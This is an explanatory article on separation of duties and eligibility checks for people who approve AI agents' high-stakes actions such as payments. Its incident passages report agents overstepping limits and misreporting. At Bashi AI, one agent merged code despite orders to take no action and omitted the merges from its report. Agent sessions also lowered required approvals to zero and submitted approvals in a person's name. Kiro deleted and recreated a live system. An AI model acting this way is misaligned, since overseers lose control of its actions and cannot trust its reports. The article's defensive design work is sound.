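# Separation of duties and eligibility checks for human approvers of AI agent actions

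## How people approve AI agent actions, and why it matters who approves

Human approval of AI agent actions is a control that requires a person to agree before an AI agent does something with serious consequences. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which can let it send a payment, delete a database or put new code into a running service. Many organisations let agents take small, reversible actions unattended and require a person's approval for the rest. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, gives examples of actions that should wait for approval, including permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and approving a high-value transaction. IMDA, the Singapore government's authority for digital technology and media, also advises organisations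 to define checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Approval checkpoints reduce the benefit that leads organisations to buy AI agents. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of the NCCoE at the US standards agency NIST, describes the appeal of agents as decision-making at scale with limited human supervision. Each approval slows the agent down, and how much the organisation gains in return depends heavily on who gives it. Two older ideas, separation of duties and eligibility, address who may approve. Separation of duties is the rule that no one person may control every step of a sensitive operation, and in particular that the person who requests an action may not approve it. Eligibility means the conditions a person must meet to approve a given action at a given time, such as holding the right role or having a high enough spending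 limit. In an eligibility check, the system uses current records to test whether the approver meets those conditions.

### The approval step

In a hypothetical company, Emma, who works in purchasing, tells the company's purchasing agent to buy equipment from a new supplier, and the agent proposes to pay the supplier $400,000. Two colleagues, Omar and Li, are authorized to approve payments. Large sums and unfamiliar payees are typical reasons to involve a person. The payments executives in the PYMNTS trade press article *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* name payment size and unfamiliar activity among the reasons a transaction goes back to an employee.

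Emma is the requester, the person whose instruction the agent is following when it proposes the action. Omar or Li will be the approver, who decides whether the action may go ahead. An enforcement point, a component outside the AI model, sits between the agent and the bank and allows or blocks each action. The administrator decided that payments like this one need approval and put Omar and Li on the list of people who can give it, but takes no part in the individual payment.

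OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, documentation for developers who build agents, describes how approval works in the company's own toolkit. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels customer orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run records an interruption and does not execute the call. The developer's application receives the pending call and a saved state of the run, approves or rejects the call, and resumes the same run from where it stopped. If the review takes a long time, the application can store the state and resume later.

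In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company systems, the system saves the complete call, with its parameters and a risk assessment, and sends a request to the approvers whom the tool's permission policy designates. Only that action waits, so the agent can carry on with other work or tell Emma that her payment is pending. Once an approver agrees, the system restores the saved call and runs exactly that call, which prevents the amount or the payee from changing in the meantime. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons and can present them to Emma. If nobody answers, the system under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* either ends the action or holds it, depending on the organisation's settings. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends a stricter rule, which is to block the action whenever the review times out or becomes unavailable.

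### Why the enforcement point sits outside the agent

Instructing an agent to wait for approval may not be enough. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup whose technical lead, Manji, ran many coding agents in parallel. On 19 August 2026, one agent merged two changes into the company's code despite explicit instructions to research, report and take no action. The agent left the merges out of its report, and the team learned of them from a routine query. The company later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Three had a technical mechanism behind them and seven had a partial one. The other 35 were only text that a later agent might or might not receive.

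Whether an action can go ahead without approval depends on who holds the credential, meaning the password, key or login session that makes the action possible. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that agents have changed who holds it. When a person approved a code change on GitHub, where many companies keep their software, that person typically also held the login session that carried the change out. With an agent, the software may hold the credential while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without approval.

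Bindschaedler and colleagues propose giving the credential to a small separate program. Before acting, this program looks up a stored record of the approval and checks that it covers the same document or payment and the same version of the rules, and that the workflow passed through an approval step. A log entry reading "Alice approved" would not be enough, because it does not identify what Alice approved or under which rules. The evidence for the design is still limited. The researchers reconstructed such records from 271,035 past traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that the scheme is feasible, but they did not compare it with an approval system in live use. They also leave it to each organisation to keep the credential away from the agent, and they observe that popular coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials.

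*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, makes the same idea a requirement: an agent's credentials must not be sufficient to approve high-risk changes. Administrator powers need the same protection. At Bashi AI, the agents worked through the technical lead's account, which could both approve changes and alter the approval rules. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the number ten seconds later. This exception was deliberate and nobody was hiding it. But every alteration of the rules that Manji found in the saved transcripts came from an agent session, so the agents could switch off the settings the company relied on to control them.

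### Where the idea comes from

Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers. In a purchasing department, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third releases the money. Anyone who invents a supplier therefore needs a colleague's help or leaves a gap in the books that a colleague can find.

In computing, the idea first appeared as a general engineering principle, "separation of privilege", one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key, because an organisation can keep the keys apart and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for them. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat the lock. Their examples were bank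 safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. The protection depends on keeping the keys apart, so requiring approval for an action adds very little if the requester can also supply the approval.

The paper's glossary also defines "prescript", a term no longer in use that closely describes the modern approval step. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

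Twelve years later, Clark and Wilson (1987) brought the bookkeeping tradition into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Clark worked at MIT and Wilson at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Most discussion of computer security at the time concerned disclosure, or keeping secrets from people without clearance, and the US Department of Defense had written its criteria around that problem. Businesses that keep accounts and control assets worry mainly about whether their data are correct. Clark and Wilson drew up a policy for data integrity from commercial practice, with separation of duties as one of its conditions. In October of the same year, a three-day meeting was held in response to the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records it.

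Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, then stated the rule in a form that fits Emma's case. No one person should be able to carry out every operation in certain sets, and the standard example is initiating a payment and authorizing it. An organisation can prevent anyone from holding both roles, or only prevent the same person from doing both steps for the same payment. Not every operation needs this restriction. In their example, authorizing a payment does, but submitting a suggestion to the administrator does not.

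Agents make it harder to keep duties separate because one piece of software can now do the work of several employees. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance directors' worry that an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments undoes decades of divided duties. A human approver restores the division, provided that the approver is a second party.

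### Four questions behind one approval

An "approved" status on a screen combines several facts about the approver. Each must be checked against different evidence, and an approval can pass one check and fail another.

| Question | What can answer it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is this person? | A password, a security key, a face scan | Is it really Omar at the keyboard? |
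| Eligibility: may this person approve this action now? | Current records of roles, limits and conflicts of interest | Does Omar have authority over a payment of 400,000 dollars today? |
| Independence: is this person separate from the request? | A comparison of the approver with the requester | Is the approver someone other than Emma? |
| Judgement: did this person decide well? | Later audits, and tests with planted errors | Did Omar look into the new supplier before he agreed? |

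The distinction between identity and eligibility is old. Saltzer and Schroeder separated "authenticate", to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, from "authorize", to grant access. Current products blur this distinction. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion piece about plans to confirm agents' actions by face scan, Tsipursky observes that a scan establishes who was present but not what that person agreed to. In his hypothetical case, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. Her face still matches, but the system ought to ask her again because the purchase is no longer the one she approved.

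Even an approver's identity can be uncertain when agents work through people's accounts. At Bashi AI, a rule required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code. Excluding changes from an automatic updating tool, all 263 changes between 3 and 16 October 2026 had such an approval on record. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead. Manji explains that some of these approvals passed on a decision the lead had made and others left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which, so no one can now establish who decided in any of the 71 cases. This account comes from the technical lead of one small company, so we can infer little about other firms from the 27 percent, but the same weakness would exist wherever an agent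 can submit approvals from a person's account.

A valid login and role do not show that an approver is independent of the person who requested the action. To check this, the system has to record who made the request, keep that name attached to the proposal while the agent works on it, and compare it with the approver's name.

Judgement is the hardest of the four questions to settle, because no check at the moment of approval can show that the approver thought about the decision. The other three can establish only that the approver has the standing to refuse, and an eligible, independent approver may still approve everything. IMDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. Tsipursky suggests a simulation to measure whether employees notice when an agent presents a convincing purchase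 request and then quietly alters one of its terms.

### Two empty approvals

Emma's payment can go out with an approval on file that is worth nothing, and this can happen in two ways.

In one arrangement, Emma approves the request herself. The agent pauses and the system asks whoever is running it to confirm, which here is Emma. Many agent products work like this by default, and for some tasks this is sensible. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an agent system for scientific computing, lets the user choose whether the agent only proposes changes, acts but asks the user to confirm the riskier steps, or acts without asking. The second setting is the default, so the user who gave the instruction also confirms those steps. That protects a researcher against an agent's mistake in the researcher's own project, but it doesn't protect a company if Emma is dishonest or has fallen for a forged invoice, because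 she would approve the request for the same reason she made it.

An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 shows how a second person's approval can be skipped even though nobody decided to remove the rule requiring it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to the report, the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer who ran it and gave it the same permissions, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the event to a misconfigured role, an error that could occur with any tool or with manual work, and stresses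 that only one service in one region was affected. It also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but that request goes to the person using the tool, who is the requester in the terms used here. Although the two accounts differ on whether AI was to blame, both say that the company afterwards made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

In the other case, Omar approves the payment after he has lost the authority to do so. Perhaps he moved to another department last week and the payment system still lists him as an approver. Ferraiolo and Kuhn assumed that an administrator would delete a person's roles when that person changed jobs or left, and their scheme depends on someone doing so in time. Omar is who he claims to be, he had no part in Emma's request, and he may have studied the supplier carefully. His approval is invalid only because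 he is no longer eligible to give it, and nothing on the screen shows this. If Li had pressed the same button that afternoon, the approval would have met the company's rules, and the log entry would have differed only in the name.

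## Separation of duties when the requester works through an agent

To stop Emma from approving her own request, the payment system needs a rule it can apply from records alone. Computer scientists have defined three kinds of separation of duties, which differ mainly in how much the system has to record about who did what. All three assume that the person who wants something done operates the software herself, so each can let her approve her own request when an agent submits it for her.

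### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Ferraiolo and Kuhn base separation of duties on roles. A person can carry out a transaction only while acting in a role, and only if the organisation has authorised the person for that role and the role for that transaction. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the organisation can add further restrictions. For example, a trainee might hold the supervisor role but be barred from some of its transactions. Separation of duties is another such restriction.

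Under static separation, no person may hold two conflicting roles. For every person u, the set of roles R(u) must not contain both "payment initiator" and "payment authorizer". Emma is an initiator, so she can never approve a payment, even one that Omar requested. The system can check this from the list of roles before anyone makes a request. Current identity-management products include this rule. According to Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, the documentation for midPoint, an administrator can declare that two roles exclude each other. The software then refuses to give both to one person, or it triggers a further step such as an extra approval.

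Dynamic separation allows a person to hold both the initiating and authorizing roles but not to use both on the same payment. Omar could request a payment on Monday and approve Emma's on Tuesday, but he could not approve his own. The system therefore has to check the user's ID as well as the role. Some role systems use the word "dynamic" for a weaker rule that only stops a person from having both roles active in one session. That rule would not protect the company, because Omar could initiate a payment, log out, and log in again to authorize it.

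Ferraiolo and Kuhn saw dynamic separation as a way to gain flexibility. They warned that a static rule may be too rigid for a business and can cost more than the loss the business would expect without it. They gave no figures, but suppose a company with three finance employees expects to lose $4,000 a year to people who approve their own payments. If a static rule forces the company to hire a fourth employee, or to hold up payments whenever its only approver is away, the rule will probably cost more than $4,000. Under a dynamic rule, all three employees can initiate and approve payments, but none can approve their own.

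Static separation prevents two people from trading approvals, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Under a dynamic rule, Omar and Li could agree to approve each other's payments, and every payment would still have two names on it. Under static separation they couldn't, because people who approve payments can't request them.

Under history-based separation, the system checks a record of a person's past actions, possibly on other items, to decide whether that person may act now. Dynamic separation is the simplest case, where the history covers only one payment. Suppose Omar added a new supplier to the company's records in March and tries to approve the first payment to that supplier in September. A dynamic rule allows this because he did not initiate the payment. But he could have invented the supplier, and a history-based rule can deny the approval because he added the supplier to the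 records.

Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model*, showed how to build a separation-of-duties rule. Their system is a graph in which people and items are points and relationships are labelled lines between them. When the system allows a request, it adds a line from the person to the item, labelled with the action. It also records denied requests. If Emma initiates a payment, the new line puts her in a category that the policy bars from authorizing that payment, even if her job would otherwise permit it.

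If an organisation wants different people to order goods, record their arrival and release the money, it needs six denial rules, two for each action. For n actions, it needs n(n − 1). Crampton and Sellwood proved that, under these rules, a person who otherwise has permission can perform one of the listed actions on an item if and only if they have not already performed a different one on it. Emma can still repeat her own step, for instance to correct the amount. Crampton and Sellwood's first, cruder version would block her correction, because it bars anyone who has acted on an item from acting on it again.

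The same model can follow a chain of lines, from Omar to the supplier and from the supplier to the payment. Crampton and Sellwood use such a chain to enforce a "Chinese Wall", a rule for consultancies whose clients compete. When a consultant opens one client's files, the system marks all of that client's competitors as blocked for that consultant. In a purchasing department, a similar rule could stop anyone who worked on one supplier's bid from approving payments to its rival.

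Roles alone cannot express such rules, because one person can have different relationships to different items. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (Crampton and Sellwood, 2018), a fuller account of the model, gives the example of a doctoral student who takes one course and teaches another. The student may read other students' coursework for the course they teach but not for the one they take.

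### How hard it is to check a static rule

Static separation is easy to check when a rule involves only two people. The software looks for anyone who holds every permission needed to make a payment. The general rule is that a sensitive task must take the cooperation of at least k people. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Bizri and Tripunitara, 2004) proves that enforcing this rule directly is coNP-complete. A violation is simple to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method is always fast at establishing that none exists. The software has to check that no group of k − 1 people has permissions that together cover the task. In a company of 200 people where a task must take four, there are 1,313,400 groups of three. A computer can check that many, but the number rises steeply as k grows.

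Role systems therefore tend to enforce a list of roles that exclude each other. The journal version of the paper, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, also covers this approach. Software can quickly check whether the current assignments respect the list, but checking whether the list guarantees the policy is again intractable. The list can fail to enforce the policy when someone gets a permission in another way. For example, a company might forbid anyone to hold both the initiator and authorizer roles, then create a "holiday cover" role that includes the permissions of both. Anyone covering for a colleague could then pay a supplier alone, even though the assignments respect the list.

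A similar difficulty arises with a newer standard, Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which grants access according to the attributes of people and resources and can change its policies in response to events. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for the NCCoE project on agents, lists NGAC among the standards the project may use. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied its "safety problem", which is whether the rules could ever let someone gain access that they should not have. This problem is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm does much better than trying every possibility, but real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case.

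The check may still be fast at an ordinary company despite these results. They matter more once a company adds agents, because each agent with its own permissions is one more member of the groups that the software must rule out. Checking each payment as it comes in avoids the problem. If the system knows who is behind a payment, comparing those people takes very little time, however many roles the company has.

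### The rule for agents

Suppose the purchasing agent has its own account with the initiator role, and Emma holds only the authorizer role. Emma tells the agent to pay the new supplier $400,000, the agent initiates the payment, and Emma approves it. Static, dynamic and history-based separation rules all allow this, even though Emma both chose the payment and approved it. Static separation allows it because Emma holds only one of the two roles, and dynamic separation allows it because the payment has two different user IDs. A history-based rule allows it because the agent and Emma each took one of the two actions.

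The system therefore has to look past the account that submitted the request to the people behind it. Let C be the set of all people who shaped the proposed action, and let A be the set of people who approved it. The rule has two conditions:

- A ∩ C = ∅, meaning that no person belongs to both sets.
- A contains at least one person.

Both sets contain people, not accounts. Without the second condition, an action that no human approved would pass, because an empty set shares no members with any other set.

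The word "shaped" needs a limit. In a loose sense, everyone who wrote the company's purchasing policy or trained the model behind the agent shaped Emma's payment, and excluding them all would leave nobody to approve it. A workable limit follows from the purpose of separation, which is to prevent one individual from abusing the system alone. A person belongs in C if they chose this particular action, fixed one of its terms, such as the payee or the amount, or could have steered the agent towards it. Writing a general rule for all purchases is not enough. Even with this limit, a wide C creates the kind of problem that Ferraiolo and Kuhn warned about, because Emma's company has only two people who can approve payments, and each one who joins C leaves fewer.

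*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies a narrow version of the rule to the documents that agents read. In its "governed" mode, a new version of a document remains a draft, which agents cannot use, until a reviewer other than its author approves it, even if the author is also a reviewer. The API that changes a document's status enforces this check, so a faulty or altered user interface cannot bypass it. ContextNest leaves the approval of agents' actions to other systems. Comparing the reviewer with the author is simple for documents because each version has one author, but many people can contribute to an agent's proposal.

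### Who belongs in C

Emma belongs in C because she gave the instruction, however much she left to the agent. If she had written only "find us a better supplier for pumps", she would still have started the work and could have added hints later. People who instruct the agent through someone else are harder to identify. If Emma's manager told her over lunch to use this supplier, he belongs in C too, but the payment system has no record of the conversation. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observed that conditions outside the computer system determine separation of duties, and software alone cannot detect the manager's involvement. A company can ask approvers to declare that they had no part in the request, so that anyone who did have a part would have to lie about it.

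The agent's developer can influence every payment it proposes without being named on any of them. One line added to the agent's standing instructions could make it favour a particular supplier for months. Tracing this influence payment by payment would require working out which changes to the agent affected which proposals. Static separation is therefore the better choice here, with a rule that anyone who can change the agent may not approve what it proposes. In the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, the commentator Surace argues that every agent should have a human owner who signs off on what it can do and which systems it can touch. The rule need not exclude an owner who only sets these limits, but it should exclude one who can also rewrite the agent's instructions.

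Someone who edits a proposal sets one of its terms. If Omar opens the pending payment, replaces the supplier's bank account number and clicks "approve", no second person has seen the new number. His edit puts him in C, so Li has to approve the edited payment. A company could reasonably exempt edits that only lower the amount, but it should not exempt a change of payee. In systems that pass the reasons for a refusal back to the agent, Omar could get the same result by refusing the payment, writing "use this account instead", and approving the agent's second attempt. Instructions that accompany a refusal therefore also count as shaping the action.

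ContextNest's rule compares the approver only with the author of the version under review, so it can miss earlier contributors. If Emma writes a whole document and a colleague then corrects a comma, the colleague is the author of the latest version. As written, the rule would let Emma approve that version. A system that approves payments should compare the approver with everyone who contributed to any earlier version whose content survives.

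The same question arises for people who write documents that the agent reads. ContextNest describes a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an outdated risk policy. The person who wrote that policy stays outside C because they only set a general rule. But if Omar entered the bank details that the agent copied into Emma's payment, he set a term of that payment and belongs in C, even if he has never used the agent.

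An agent that uses the approver's credentials can defeat the comparison of names. Suppose Omar lets an assistant agent work in his account, and the agent approves Emma's payment. The log shows a request from Emma and an approval from Omar, so the comparison passes. But no person made the decision, so A is empty and the payment fails the second condition. Some of the approvals from the technical lead's account at Bashi AI had this problem. An attack could look the same. Enterprise Security Tech cites security guidance warning that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. The log can also name the wrong requester. If Emma instructs an agent that runs in Omar's account, the system records Omar as the requester, and Emma can approve her own payment.

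*OpenPort Protocol* partly addresses this by requiring that an agent's credentials not be enough to approve high-risk changes. People approve through a separate administrative interface, and the specification recommends an extra confirmation step for high-risk changes. However, the rule doesn't require the approver to be a different person from the requester, so if Emma has access to the interface, she can sign in and approve what she told the agent to do. The specification describes the interface as a natural place to enforce separation of duties, but the company would have to add a check there that the approver isn't Emma. OpenPort also doesn't protect against a malicious administrator who controls the system.

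One person may have two accounts, such as one for everyday use and another for administrative work. If Emma requests the payment from one and approves it from the other, a comparison of user IDs finds two users, even though A and C both contain Emma. She could also use both accounts to satisfy a rule that requires two approvers. ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so it would have the same weakness when someone has two addresses. Conversely, several people may share one account. If Emma and Omar both use the finance department's login, an approval from it could have come from either, so the system should not accept it for a payment that either of them shaped.

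A scheduled agent may have no current requester. Suppose an agent reorders stock every night under an instruction that Omar wrote in January. The system may record the requester as "scheduler" rather than Omar, and so let him approve the order. But Omar chose what the agent would buy and when, so he belongs in C for every order that follows from his instruction. Anyone who later changed the instruction, or the stock threshold that triggered tonight's order, also belongs in C. If Omar has left the company, somebody else should review the instruction and take responsibility for it. That person then joins C, because the agent continues to buy on their decision.

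Two agents that approve each other's work add no person to A. The purchasing agent proposes a payment, an accounts agent compares it with the order and approves it, and on other days they swap roles. Each payment carries two identities, but both agents' instructions may trace back to Emma. Even if the accounts agent works for Omar, he has not considered this payment. At most he told his agent to approve anything under a certain amount that matched an order. That is a standing policy about which payments need no human approval, and the company should record it as one. The second agent may still catch mistakes, and a company can run it as an additional check before a person decides.

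### What the system has to record

The system can apply the rule only if it has recorded who belongs in each set. The cases above call for different records:

| Case | Record needed to decide it |
|---|---|
| Person who gave the instruction | That person's identity, attached to the task from the first instruction onwards |
| Owner or developer | Who can change the agent's code, instructions or settings, and what they changed |
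| Someone who edited the proposal | Every version, with the author of each change and any comments sent back with a refusal |
| Agent using the approver's credentials | Whether a person or an agent submitted the approval |
| One person with two accounts | A staff register that links every account to a person |
| Scheduled agent | The author of the standing instruction, later changes to it, and its present owner |
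| Two agents approving each other | The person for whom each agent acts, and any person who considered this action |

An organisation cannot keep several of these records if the agent has no identity of its own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents in their own user accounts. Either way, the agent can impersonate the user, and the organisation can no longer prove who did what. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

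The system needs to record both the agent's own identity and its link to the person it acts for. In the earlier example, Emma could pass all three kinds of separation because the agent had its own account but no recorded link to her. If the agent works in her account instead, the records show her name but don't distinguish her decisions from the agent's. With both recorded, an entry shows that the purchasing agent proposed this payment on Emma's instruction.

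OpenPort's audit records contain some of the information needed. They have separate fields for the identity under which the agent acts and the operator who approved, along with identifiers for the agent's software and the key it used. They also link each executed action to the draft that the operator approved. However, the acting identity may be a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Comparing the two fields would then show only that the approver is not the service account, which is true of every human approver, including Emma.

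Agents also pass work to other agents, so tracing an action back one link often does not reach the person who requested it. Emma might instruct a purchasing agent, which asks a research agent to find a supplier and then asks a payment agent to prepare the transfer. To trace the transfer to Emma, the system must follow the chain of delegation backwards, and each step must record who delegated the task, to which agent, and with what authority. The chain can also branch. If Omar had given the research agent a list of preferred suppliers for this purchase, he would belong in C through that branch. If a link is missing, the system cannot determine who is in C or confirm that the approver is independent, so the safe response is to hold the action until someone has established where it came from.

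Standards for such chains are at an early stage. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development. The tokens would carry information about authority along a series of people and agents and help ensure that this authority narrows at each handover. Booth and colleagues would also track where an agent's prompts and input data came from, which would help identify people who shaped an action through documents. On the central problem, their paper poses questions about how a system should handle authority that one party exercises on behalf of another, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can authorize its actions.

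Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, said in a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), that those questions drew over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, but the project page still lists the status as "soliciting comments".

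### When the user is both requester and approver

Personal assistants raise an objection to the rule. A user asks an assistant agent to book a flight, the agent finds one for $600, and the user confirms the purchase. The user is in both A and C, but requiring a second person would be absurd because the money and the trip are the user's own. If the rule forbids something so ordinary, it may look wrong, or at least far too broad.

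ContextNest's separation-of-duties rule for documents is off by default, and a new document becomes available to agents as soon as its author creates it. The designers consider this suitable for personal collections and other settings where the same person writes and uses the documents.

The traveller's confirmation serves a different purpose from Omar's approval. The traveller is consenting to his or her own action, while independent control protects someone else from the requester. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's discussion of ownership helps explain why Emma needs this control and the traveller does not. They pointed out that in many organisations, information belongs to the organisation and not to the people who use it. Emma is likewise spending her employer's money, so her consent cannot stand in for the company's. The traveller can consent to the spending because the money is his or her own.

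Which rule applies therefore does not depend on the kind of software. If Emma uses the same personal assistant to book a business trip on a company card, her confirmation does not protect the company's interest. Likewise, if the holders of a shared bank account have agreed that large withdrawals need both of them, one holder's confirmation is not enough. A fraudster can also talk someone into confirming a transfer of their own money. A second person might notice what the owner has missed, which is a reason to offer that help, but the owner has no duty to anyone else to accept it.

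A tool can also move from personal to shared use without anyone revisiting the setting. In ContextNest, turning on the author rule takes a one-line configuration change, but somebody has to make it when colleagues start to rely on the documents. The NCCoE project will not settle the personal case soon, because Booth and colleagues limit its first phase to agents inside organisations, where the organisation can see and control them, and leave agents for individuals to possible later work. NIST's blog post adds that a business dealing with a consumer's agent may be unable to tell it from the consumer, especially if the consumer has given the agent a password. The business then cannot be sure that the consumer consented.

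Systems that serve both purposes can at least use a different term for each. If the log records "confirmed by requester" when the user agrees to an action and "approved" only when someone outside C does, an auditor can see which payments had independent control.

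## What makes a person eligible to approve

Most people in Emma's company, such as the receptionist and the warehouse staff, are independent of the $400,000 payment, but the company would not want any of them to release the money. An approver must also be eligible, which usually means meeting four conditions about the person and one about the login. The person must currently work in an approving role, have authority over this resource and amount, be competent to judge this kind of action, and have no conflict of interest. They must also have logged in recently, by a method strong enough for the action. Omar's ten years of experience do not raise his spending limit, and in general strength on one condition cannot make up for failing another, so an approval should count only if every condition holds.

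### Testing each condition

The employment and role test checks whether the person is on duty and holds an approving role, which are often recorded in different places. For example, the company directory, which lists accounts and roles, may show Li as an active payment approver while the personnel system shows that Li is on parental leave until March. If Li approves Emma's payment from home, Li may meet the spending limit, training and login requirements, and the approval fails only because Li is not on duty. A test that uses only the directory would wrongly accept the approval.

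Authority covers both what a person may approve and how much they may commit. Suppose Omar may approve up to $500,000, but only for the head office, and Emma's equipment is for the factory. The amount is within his limit, but he has no authority over the factory's budget. The test compares the pending payment's budget and amount with Omar's entry in the company's list of spending authorities. It should add up all payments for the same order, because a limit on single payments is easy to get around, even by accident. If Omar's limit were $250,000, an agent could split the purchase into two payments of $200,000, each under the limit.

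When an action has no price, authority depends on the resource. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vuppala, describes an employee who asks an AI assistant for access to a customer dashboard. After the designated approver agrees, a separate program checks that this approver still has authority over that dashboard. It takes the dashboard and the level of access from the stored request, not from the agent's description. An eligibility check needs the same precaution, because an agent could otherwise make Omar look eligible by labelling the factory's equipment a head office purchase.

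Software cannot measure competence directly, so it has to check a substitute, such as whether the person completed a course on supplier fraud within the past year. Suppose Omar started his job on Monday with the right role and approval limit, but has never learned that a last-minute change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. He fails only the competence condition. A course certificate would show that he attended and perhaps passed an exam, but not that he judges suppliers well. His manager could assess that by reviewing a sample of his decisions every six months. The training should also cover the agent, because an accountant with long experience of human colleagues may not know what kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

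An approver who took no part in the request may still have a conflict of interest. For example, Omar's sister might own the new supplier. The system can compare the supplier's name with the interests Omar has declared, but it cannot detect a friendship or an undeclared loan, and somebody has to judge whether a small shareholding matters. The directory can reveal one kind of conflict without any declaration. If Omar reports to Emma, he could lose a promotion by refusing her request, even if he has no stake in the supplier. A company can bar people from approving their own managers' requests.

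The login condition protects against someone else acting as Omar. If he logs in at nine and goes to lunch with his laptop open, a colleague can approve the payment in his name, even though every record about Omar is correct. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) defines three levels of assurance for logins. At the middle level, a person logs in with two factors, such as a device and a password, and the login should last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity. The highest level requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its hardware. At that level, a login may last at most 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes without activity.

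Even the highest level would therefore let someone who logged in at 8 a.m. and kept working approve an action at 7 p.m. That may be reasonable for reading invoices, but the company can require a new login at the moment someone approves a large payment. Tsipursky notes that the guidelines do not create a protocol for approving agents' actions, so each organisation has to decide which approvals need a new login.

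Software can read part of the answer to each condition from records, but all of them also depend on somebody's judgement:

| Condition | What software can read | What people must judge or review |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and role | Directory and personnel records | Whether the role should still carry approval rights |
| Authority over resource and amount | Spending limits; the listed owner of each system | Whether the limits are sensible; who decides when a system has no listed owner |
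| Competence and training | Course dates and exam results | Whether the person decides such cases well |
| Freedom from conflict | Declared interests and reporting lines | Undeclared interests; whether a declared one matters |
| Strong, recent login | Method and time of the login | How strong and how recent a login this kind of action needs |

Software can automatically check an approver's employment, authority and login details on every approval. For competence and conflicts of interest, it mostly checks that a person made a judgement earlier and that the judgement has not expired. Showing all five as green ticks makes them look equally certain when they are not. The agent must also be unable to edit any of these records, because otherwise it could make someone eligible who should not be.

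Each condition leaves fewer eligible approvers. With Li on leave and Omar ruled out by his sister's ties to the supplier, nobody in Emma's company can approve the payment. The system should then hold the payment and ask a substitute whom the company named in advance. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also recommends an escalation path for when the main reviewers are unavailable. The substitute has to pass the same eligibility tests. Otherwise, an urgent request could easily bypass those tests when Omar and Li are both away.

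### What a face match or a security key shows

Several companies now sell identity checks that run when a person approves an agent's action. Of the five conditions, these checks strengthen only the login condition, and they differ in what they establish about the login.

W3C's *Web Authentication* is the web standard behind security keys and passkeys, credentials that a device stores in place of a password. Its third version became an official recommendation in August 2026. The standard distinguishes user presence from user verification. A presence test shows that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. Verification shows that the device recognised its user through a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. If Omar leaves his security key in his laptop, Emma can pass the presence test by touching it, but she would fail verification unless she knew his PIN.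 *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the founder of a technology company, adds that a successful verification does not by itself identify which method the person used. The payment system may therefore be unable to tell whether verification used Omar's fingerprint or a PIN that many of his colleagues know.

NIST also requires authentication intent, which means that the person must respond explicitly to each login request. This is meant to make it harder for malware on a computer to use someone's key without their knowledge, and it would also hinder an AI agent running on Omar's laptop. NIST recommends intent at its middle level and requires it at the highest. A face scan may not show intent, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. In that situation, the guidelines require an explicit step, such as tapping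 a button. They also require a face or fingerprint to be used together with a physical device.

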